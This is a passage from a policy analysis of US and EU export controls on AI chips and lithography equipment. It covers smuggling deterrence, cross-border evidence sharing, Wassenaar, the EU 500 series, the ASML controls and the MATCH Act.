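The maximum American civil penalty would be about $7.4 million, well above the profit. If being caught means losing the profit and paying the full fine, smuggling is still profitable on average as long as the chance of being caught is below 21 percent at the lower profit and 37 percent at the higher one. Under the Dutch limit of just over €1 million, those thresholds rise to roughly 63 and 78 percent. A fine based on a percentage of turnover does not help much against a shell company that has sold nothing else. French law handles this case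 better because its fine rises with the value of the goods.

The same profit would pay for dummy servers, a rented warehouse and a cooperative lawyer, so the extra costs Avellar and Grunewald want to impose would have to be large to matter. Prison is a stronger deterrent, but only for people the police can arrest, and several of the defendants in the American cases are at large.

For an established company, the worst American penalty is often a denial order, which cuts it off from goods subject to the EAR. A server maker might not survive one, but the owners of the Prague company would close it and register another. Raising the maximum fine would therefore do less to stop shell companies than finding more of their shipments.

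### Passing evidence across the Atlantic

BIS may learn about the Prague company from an informant, a bank or an intelligence report. It can tell Czech officials informally, and they can watch the warehouse. But a court needs admissible evidence to convict anyone, such as bank statements, e-mails and signed end-user certificates.

Customs services can exchange information fairly quickly under a 1997 EU–US agreement, but the receiving side generally needs permission to use it for another purpose. For searches, bank records and witness statements, prosecutors use mutual legal assistance treaties. Each request goes from one justice ministry to the other and then to a local prosecutor or court. This can take many months, while a shipment of twenty servers can reach Shenzhen within a week.

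Requests can fail because US and European law differ. Authorities will generally search a building for another country only if the conduct would also be a crime under their own law. If the Prague company sends H100s to Hong Kong without a licence, it breaks both Czech and American law, so a request would meet this condition. The Rotterdam distributor's sale of the same servers to a Chinese-owned firm in Frankfurt may be a crime in the United States, but EU law normally allows it, so a Dutch judge could refuse to order a search. The same problem arises with A100s going to Shanghai if they are still below the EU threshold.

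BIS often settles cases with companies itself for a civil penalty, which makes it harder to get help from EU authorities. The EU–US agreement on legal assistance lets administrative agencies ask for help only if they are investigating with a view to prosecution or a criminal referral. When BIS expects neither, it has to rely on the company's cooperation.

It can also demand documents from the distributor directly, but a European company may not be free to hand them over. Under EU data-protection law, a foreign agency's order is not by itself a sufficient reason to transfer personal data, such as the names and messages of a customer's staff. A French law of 1968 also forbids companies to supply commercial documents for foreign proceedings except through treaty channels.

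European investigators also face delays in getting evidence from the United States. If the Prague company used an American e-mail service, Czech police would normally have to ask the US Justice Department for the messages, and an American judge would have to find probable cause. The EU and the United States began negotiating a faster route for electronic evidence in 2019 but still had no agreement in 2025.

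Even when the evidence is complete, the accused may never be tried. Germany does not extradite its own citizens to the United States, so a German broker would have to be tried in Germany, under German law. The German prosecutor would need the American evidence in a form that could be shown to the defence. If the case began with an intercepted phone call, the agency that recorded it might let the prosecution fail rather than disclose the recording.

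## How the allies coordinate and what closer alignment would take

American and European investigators would have less trouble using each other's evidence if their laws required licences for the same sales. Since 2021, governments on both sides have worked towards this through a formal council, a trade deal and long-running talks about one Dutch company. Their lists of controlled goods are now fairly similar, but they have no common policy on who may buy them.

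### The Wassenaar Arrangement

Under the Wassenaar Arrangement, which is not a treaty, 42 states agree on common lists of weapons and dual-use goods. Each member puts the lists into its own law and decides for itself whether to grant a licence. Members only have to tell each other about some of the sales they refuse. The arrangement's Cold War predecessor, CoCom, was much stricter because a member generally needed the others' consent before selling a listed item to the Soviet bloc.

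Every member must agree before an item goes on the lists. CSIS found that members usually get one chance a year to add items, and that an addition can take up to three years even in good conditions. Nvidia went from the H100 to the much faster B200 in less time than that. Russia, which is also a member, has blocked new entries for emerging technologies since its full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022, though members have still agreed on some smaller changes.

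Wassenaar would be a poor tool against China even if Russia were not a member, because its founding document says that it "will not be directed against any state or group of states". Its members could not have used it to adopt anything like the American controls of October 2022, which applied to China as a whole. Taiwan, where TSMC makes most of the world's advanced chips, is not a member.

The military catch-all in Article 4 of the EU Dual-Use Regulation applies only to countries under an arms embargo because Wassenaar members had agreed to control unlisted goods on the same condition.

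### From national lists to the 500 series

Like-minded governments bypassed the Russian veto by agreeing on the text of new entries among themselves and then adding them to their national lists. CSIS calls this informal approach "Wassenaar minus one". Spain did this in 2023, and France, Britain and Canada did so in 2024. Britain's entries, whose numbers begin with PL, took effect in April 2024. As first adopted, they dealt mainly with quantum technology and chip manufacturing, not AI chips.

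In September 2024 BIS added similar items to the US list and created a licence exception for countries that had adopted equivalent controls. The exception gave companies in those countries easier access to American goods. This is the best example so far of the United States rewarding alignment instead of demanding it.

National lists worked badly inside the EU because each one fully bound only its own country's exporters. China or the United States could also pressure each government separately.

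The European Commission solved part of this in 2025 by moving many of the new entries into Annex I as the "500 series". The name comes from the EU's numbering system. In 3A501, the 3 stands for electronics and the A for equipment and components. The next digit shows where the control came from: 0 for Wassenaar, 1 for the missile regime, 2 for the nuclear suppliers' group and 3 for the group on chemical and biological weapons. The Commission used 5 for controls that the EU states had accepted but the full membership of an international regime had not.

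The regulation lets the Commission add such entries to Annex I only to reflect commitments that member states have already accepted in the international regimes. Holland High Tech, a Dutch industry network, cites a Financial Times report that this was the first time since the 2022 invasion that the Commission had acted without international consensus. The network says the change centralises enforcement in Brussels, but the change centralised only the list, not licensing or inspections.

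The 500 series probably explains why national lists have become rarer. *Transatlantic cooperation on AI and national security* (Calcara, April 2026) counted Germany and Lithuania among the countries with national lists, but neither appeared in the Commission's July compilation.

### What the transatlantic forums produced

The EU and the United States set up the Trade and Technology Council in 2021. Ministers met about twice a year until 2024, and one of the council's working groups dealt with export controls. That group's best results concerned Russia. Within days of the 2022 invasion of Ukraine, the two sides restricted much the same goods. They later agreed on a Common High-Priority List of items that Russia needed for its weapons, such as microelectronics and computer-controlled machine tools.

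The council achieved nothing comparable on China. The 27 EU governments lack the shared purpose on China that the invasion had given them. After three years of council meetings, the Biden administration still put 17 EU countries in the middle tier of its AI Diffusion Rule. Calcara calls that probably the lowest point in transatlantic relations on AI, and thinks the council is unlikely to return in its old form.

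The next attempt was part of a tariff deal. In a joint statement of 21 August 2025, the EU said it intended to buy at least $40 billion of American AI chips for its computing centres. It also planned to adopt security requirements in line with American ones, to keep technology from leaking to "destinations of concern". The United States promised to try to make chip exports easier once those requirements were in place.

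The statement is not binding and names no chip, buyer or deadline. The Commission buys few chips itself, so the $40 billion depends on what companies and national governments order. The Commission adopted the 500 series less than three weeks later, but national officials had been working on those entries since 2023, so the statement contributed little to them.

In December 2025 the US State Department launched Pax Silica, an initiative to keep China from controlling parts of the AI supply chain. By April 2026 Sweden and Greece had signed up, according to Calcara, but the EU had not. The Netherlands hesitated to join an American-led project that bypassed Brussels. It is unclear whether Washington left the EU out deliberately. Pax Silica imposes no licensing requirements, and the two EU countries that matter most for chipmaking machines, the Netherlands and Germany, were outside it.

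### The Dutch controls on ASML

American pressure on the Netherlands has produced more than any of these forums have. The Dutch company ASML is the only supplier of extreme ultraviolet lithography machines, which are needed to make the most advanced chips. Under US pressure, the Dutch government has kept those machines out of China since 2019. In January 2023 the United States, the Netherlands and Japan reportedly agreed to restrict some of the older deep ultraviolet machines as well. The Dutch rules took effect that September, and in September 2024 the government extended them to two more ASML models.

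These controls cover chipmaking machines, not finished chips, but they affect AI chips in the long run because a Chinese factory with enough good lithography machines could make processors that no export law would cover.

The deal had gaps from the start. CSIS quotes Kevin Wolf, a former senior Commerce Department official, who told the US Senate in February 2023 that the deal would not stop Dutch or Japanese citizens from helping advanced chip factories in China. It also had no counterpart to the Entity List and no special controls on supplying Chinese companies that make chipmaking equipment.

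Delayed enforcement was another problem. The Dutch and Japanese governments announced their plans in March 2023, but Japan did not enforce its controls until July and the Netherlands did not until September. Chinese buyers used the delay to stockpile equipment. According to a Financial Times analysis cited by CSIS, China imported $5 billion of chipmaking equipment in June and July 2023, up from $2.9 billion in the same months of 2022, and most of it came from the Netherlands and Japan.

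The deal was also not entirely voluntary. Calcara writes that the Biden administration reportedly proposed using the foreign direct product rule against the Netherlands if the Dutch did not tighten their controls. When BIS extended that rule to foreign-made equipment in December 2024, it exempted countries with their own controls, including the Netherlands.

### The American case for matching rules

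American supporters of alignment argue that uneven rules hurt American companies without denying China anything. If an American company cannot sell an etching machine to a factory in Shanghai but a Japanese company can, the factory still gets its machine, and the Japanese company has more money for research. The Office of Senator Pete Ricketts' *Ricketts, Kim to Introduce MATCH Act* (2026) presents the bill as a way to level the playing field and close loopholes in the rules on servicing machines. These machines need regular maintenance, so a Dutch engineer can keep a factory running after the American engineers have left.

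When a country controls only what leaves its own territory, companies can avoid the controls by moving production abroad. In 2019 Japan began to require individual licences for exports of certain chipmaking chemicals to South Korea. A World Bank analysis cited by CSIS found that Japanese companies moved production to their South Korean subsidiaries. This defeated the purpose of the control but was legal, because Japan had no equivalent of the foreign direct product rule, and the EU has none either.

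The American side sometimes overstates its case. *STATEMENT*, from an advocacy group called the Vandenberg Coalition, says that Dutch and Japanese companies do not face restrictions matching those on American ones. The rules do differ, but both countries have controlled important machines since 2023. Calcara reports that some European officials, for their part, suspected Washington of protecting American toolmakers, which regularly got licences for China while the Dutch government applied strict controls to ASML. American officials could answer that ASML was earning a growing share of its revenue in China. Both complaints can be fair, since each side was looking at a different set of machines.

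### The European case for caution

European governments depend on the United States for the chips they are trying to control. The EU has about 4 percent of the world's AI computing power, according to Calcara, and its planned AI "gigafactories" are likely to rely heavily on American-designed chips. This dependence makes it risky to refuse an American request, but it also makes governments reluctant to tie their laws more closely to those of a supplier that might restrict sales to them.

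Europe has some leverage in return. Besides ASML, it has the German companies Zeiss and Trumpf, which supply ASML's optics and lasers, and the Belgian research centre IMEC. Calcara argues that Europe struggles to use these assets together. The Netherlands can threaten to withhold cooperation on lithography but has no say over German lasers, and Germany has no say over Dutch licences.

China's retaliation has often hurt European industry. The European Parliament's *Opportunities and challenges presented by a comprehensive artificial intelligence strategy* (2026) called China's repeated restrictions on rare earths unjustified and said they had disrupted supplies to chip companies. The Nexperia dispute stopped car factories within weeks. CSIS's *New Momentum, Old Problems* adds that in April 2026 China combined its countermeasures in a single regulation on supply-chain security. A country that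 acts alone, as the Netherlands has, is easy for China to retaliate against.

Many member states also want export control to remain a national power, because the EU treaties leave national security to them. Calcara quotes some of them as saying that "the Commission has no role to play" in export control. The article he cites for the quotation was about arms exports, where states most want national control, so their resistance to common rules on chips may be weaker than the quotation suggests.

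The strongest European argument against closer alignment is that Washington trades away its own rules. In 2025 the Trump administration restricted Nvidia's H20, then allowed it again a few months later, apparently in return for Chinese rare earths and with a reported 15 percent fee for the US government. It suspended the Affiliates Rule in a truce with Beijing and soon afterwards moved to allow H200 sales. If the Netherlands had banned H200 sales to China in 2025 as a favour to Washington, it would have faced Chinese retaliation and got nothing in return, and Dutch companies would have been shut out of the market in January 2026 while Nvidia applied for licences.

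Calcara attributes the changes in American policy to its three competing purposes: denying technology to China, keeping an industrial lead, and making deals. A European official can agree with the first purpose without wanting to help with the other two.

### Whether chip controls can hold China back

Some critics doubt that better coordination would achieve much. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) argues that controls on chips alone will largely fail to slow Chinese AI. Smuggling is profitable, developers can get more out of each chip through better algorithms and memory management, and countries benefit from using AI widely as well as from building the best model. Its main example is DeepSeek, the Chinese developer that released a strong model at much lower cost than its American rivals.

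DeepSeek's success is as much evidence of late and badly drawn controls as of clever engineering. According to CSIS, DeepSeek trained its R1 model on H800 chips, which the United States did not restrict until October 2023. An earlier model reportedly used A100s that the company had stockpiled before the 2022 controls. Better algorithms also help whoever has more chips, so they do not cancel an American lead in computing power.

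Chatham House accepts that the controls have limited Chinese companies' computing power. It would keep them and add checks on who uses powerful models through the cloud and limits on what users can do with them. These measures would need allied cooperation even more than chip controls do, because a customer refused by an American cloud provider can try a German one within minutes.

Slowing China down by a few years may still be valuable to a defence ministry, but it is worth less to a carmaker that loses its supply of rare-earth magnets. Much of the disagreement between the allies comes from who bears which losses.

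### A new agreement among chip-producing states

The most direct alternative to Wassenaar is a smaller group of countries that make chips or the machines for them: the United States, the Netherlands, Germany, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan. Each would adopt the same control list in its own law. To avoid the mistakes of 2023, they would also have to agree on how to review licence applications for exports to China and start the controls on the same day. Most governments do not recognise Taiwan as a state, so it would probably have to take part informally.

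Calcara favours a "club" of this kind in the long run, with the EU as a member. Besides controlling exports, members would build a common market, share the costs of security policy and stop using unilateral pressure on each other. He does not think this is realistic in the near future. Chatham House also wants shared controls, because smugglers look for gaps between national ones.

The main objection to closer alignment is that nobody is in a position to negotiate it. CSIS's *New Momentum* reports that BIS has restricted staff travel to Wassenaar meetings, cut back its contacts with foreign governments and lost many of the experts who negotiated earlier deals. Changing Dutch and Japanese law would also take time and require legislative votes. The paper goes too far in saying that neither government can control items outside Wassenaar, since both did so in 2023.

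Supporters can reply that three countries reached a deal in 2023 without a treaty and that the 500 series already provides a lot of agreed text. Getting Washington to bind itself would be harder. European governments would want a promise that no member will relax a control without consulting the others, and a president who uses chip rules to bargain is unlikely to give one.

### A European entity list or ownership test

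The EU could add a list of restricted buyers to the Dual-Use Regulation, or require a licence for sales to any company at least half owned by a listed buyer. American officials have long complained that Europe lacks such tools. In May 2026 the European Parliament asked the Commission for a targeted revision of the regulation to address advanced AI that other countries might use for defence or surveillance. Parliament did not mention a list of restricted buyers, but a revision would be the natural place to add one.

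Because the regulation is trade law, the Parliament and a qualified majority of governments (at least 15 of the 27, representing at least 65 percent of the EU's population) can amend it. One government with close ties to Beijing could not block the creation of a list by itself, as it could with sanctions, which require all 27 governments to agree.

Agreeing on which companies to list would be harder. Governments would object that listing a company is a national security judgement, which is theirs to make. A listed company could challenge the decision in court, and China would probably retaliate against the EU as a whole. But the EU already restricts dual-use exports to named Chinese companies in its Russia sanctions, and its asset freezes include an ownership test. A licence requirement is milder than either, because officials can still approve a sale.

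A new list would not by itself affect the twenty H100 servers that the Rotterdam distributor sends to a Chinese-owned company in Frankfurt. To cover them, the EU would have to require licences for sales between member states depending on who owns the buyer. The Commission would find this awkward to propose, because it objected to the AI Diffusion Rule for putting barriers inside the single market.

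### Recognising each other's refusals

The allies could also agree to respect each other's refusals. If Germany refused a licence for a trading company in Dubai, BIS would refuse the same sale or at least consult Berlin before approving it. EU members already have to consult each other in this way. Extending the arrangement to the US would require little new law, because each side would keep its own lists and officials.

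None of the governments involved has formally proposed this. The closest proposal is Calcara's suggestion of a small, informal EU–US group that would share information on diversion and align enforcement more closely.

Automatic recognition of each other's license refusals would be difficult because the allies refuse licenses for different reasons. A Dutch court would not block a Dutch company's sale just because American customers were waiting for the same chips. Refusals based on secret intelligence would cause the same problems in court as a shared watchlist. A duty to consult would avoid most of these problems, since a Dutch official could hear the American reasons and still decide under Dutch law.

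The bigger weakness is that refusals are rare and smugglers seldom apply for licences. The rule would mainly stop an established buyer that is refused a licence in one country and then applies in another, which is worth doing but addresses only a small part of the problem.

### American compulsion and the MATCH Act

The last route is for the United States to extend its own rules to allied companies whether or not their governments agree. Representative Michael Baumgartner introduced a bill for this purpose on 2 April, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware Act* (2026), or MATCH Act. He offered a softer version later that month, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 8170* (2026). The Foreign Affairs Committee advanced the bill on 22 April, according to AIP's *Multilateral Alignment of Technology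 Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act of 2026* (2026).

Under both versions, US officials first identify the machines that China cannot make and the Chinese factories that make advanced chips. They then ask allied governments to restrict the same machines and factories. If an ally has not done so by the deadline, the Commerce Department must apply American controls to equipment from that country.

| | As introduced | Substitute of April 2026 |
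|---|---|---|
| Time for allies to act | 150 days | 240 days |
| Possible extension | Up to 90 days, once | Up to 60 days, once |
| Machines | At least all immersion lithography machines and several other types | Those that officials identify |
| Chinese customers | Advanced factories, plus named companies such as Huawei and their affiliates | Advanced factories that officials identify |
| Applications | Refused | Normally refused |

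The jurisdiction is as broad as in BIS's December 2024 rule on equipment, covering any machine that contains even one chip made with American technology. The Commerce Department could also act indirectly, by restricting what ASML may do with the American parts it buys. Servicing would need a licence too, so ASML could lose maintenance contracts on machines it sold years ago.

An ally can get the American controls lifted by adopting equivalent ones. Under the substitute, however, US officials must reimpose them within 60 days if they find that the ally has materially weakened its controls, including through the way it handles licences. American officials would in effect be reviewing Dutch licensing decisions, which is largely what the sovereignty dispute is about. The Netherlands might agree to control the same machines but still refuse to let Washington judge how it handles licences.

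The MATCH Act has come close to passing. Its supporters, like those of the Chip Security Act, sought to pass it as part of the annual defence bill. Beijing denounced the plan in July as a threat to global supply chains (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*). On 8 December, IO+'s *U.S. law affecting ASML may be postponed until 2027* (2026) reported that Senator Ruben Gallego, a Democrat, thought the act was too broad and might be delayed until the next year. The text of the defence bill, released later that day, included the act, and the House could vote within days (Shepardson and Freifeld, 2026, *US House set to consider defense bill with new China chip restrictions*). Chris McGuire, the former official who criticised BIS over the headquarters test, told Reuters that the new text was softer than the original but would still forbid the use of American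 technology in several advanced tools that allies can now sell to China.

European governments have campaigned hard against the MATCH Act. The Dutch trade minister, Sjoerd Sjoerdsma, told parliament that the Netherlands "will not have its policies dictated to it", according to Xinhua's *Roundup* (2026). He planned to lobby in Washington on 9 and 10 December. The prime minister, Rob Jetten, called the bill "extremely unwise", according to Chen's *US bid to extend China tech curbs ‘comes at allies’ expense’* (2026) in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times. The Dutch parliament also wrote to Congress, arguing that the bill could undermine the technological lead it is supposed to protect (The Hague Insider, *Dutch parliament sends letter urging US Congress to rethink MATCH Act*, 2026).

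At a meeting on 30 November, Germany, France, Belgium, Portugal and Sweden supported the Dutch position. Xinhua's *European allies oppose U.S. chip export control bill* (2026), citing Politico, quotes the EU trade commissioner, Maroš Šefčovič, as saying that controls between allies "must be agreed, not imposed". He also said that European controls are effective and that there is no leakage, but he has little basis for saying this because EU law does not require anyone to check where exported goods end up.

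The Dutch have a lot of money at stake. ASML could lose up to $9 billion in sales, according to IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026). China provided 27 percent of the company's revenue in 2025, according to CSIS. IO+ more recently put the share at about a fifth.

CSIS's *New Momentum* also raises a practical objection. China's two big memory-chip makers, CXMT and YMTC, rely on ASML's machines. If ASML stopped supplying and servicing those machines, the two companies would make fewer chips, and data centres in Europe and the United States would pay more for memory. Memory is already in severe shortage, and prices rose by about 90 percent in the first quarter of 2026.

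The same paper warns that new restrictions would speed up China's efforts to build its own machines, and argues that Washington should sell more to keep China dependent. But it also reports that Chinese companies meet only about 1 percent of the country's need for lithography machines. China has been trying hard to change that for years, regardless of the MATCH Act. Dependence also gives the allies leverage only if they are willing to stop selling at some point.

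Supporters of the bill have a good reply to the complaint that Washington trades its rules away. A president can suspend a BIS rule overnight, as happened with the Affiliates Rule, but changing a statute requires an act of Congress. CSIS lists this loss of flexibility as a drawback for the White House, but it is one of the bill's few attractions for a Dutch minister who worries about being left to enforce a strict rule alone.

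Forcing European governments to match US controls may still do more harm than good, because BIS needs Dutch and German customs officers to stop shipments and Dutch prosecutors to act on its evidence. The European Commission could also add the MATCH Act to the EU's blocking statute, much as European governments defied the US pipeline rules in 1982.

### What each route would fix

| Route | Reach abroad | Ownership | Shell companies | Enforcement |
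|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement among chip-producing states | Better, mainly for goods made in member countries | Only if members adopt a common test | Little effect | Better if members share evidence |
| EU entity list or ownership test | No change | Much better for exports from the EU; no change within it | Helps only when records show the real owner | More cases for the same officials |
| Recognition of refusals | No change | Slightly better | A new company would not match the old refusal | Slightly better |
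| MATCH Act | Much better for chipmaking machines; no change for AI chips | Broad for affiliates in the first version | Little effect | Probably worse, if allies stop cooperating |

All four routes work least well against shell companies because they depend on someone knowing who the buyer is. The Prague company, whose owner on paper is Czech, would pass screening under a new treaty as easily as it does now.

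Calcara's informal group might do more about such a company than the larger schemes, and it would cost very little. If BIS had a tip about the company's director and Czech officials knew that its warehouse was empty, they could connect the two on a monthly call. Congress and the EU would not have to change any export control law first, though the officials would need a legal basis for exchanging personal data. They could start with a less divisive subject, such as the older types of chip that Calcara suggests, and move on to AI chips once they trusted each other. BIS would have to give its staff time for the calls, but it has lately been cutting back on contact with foreign governments.
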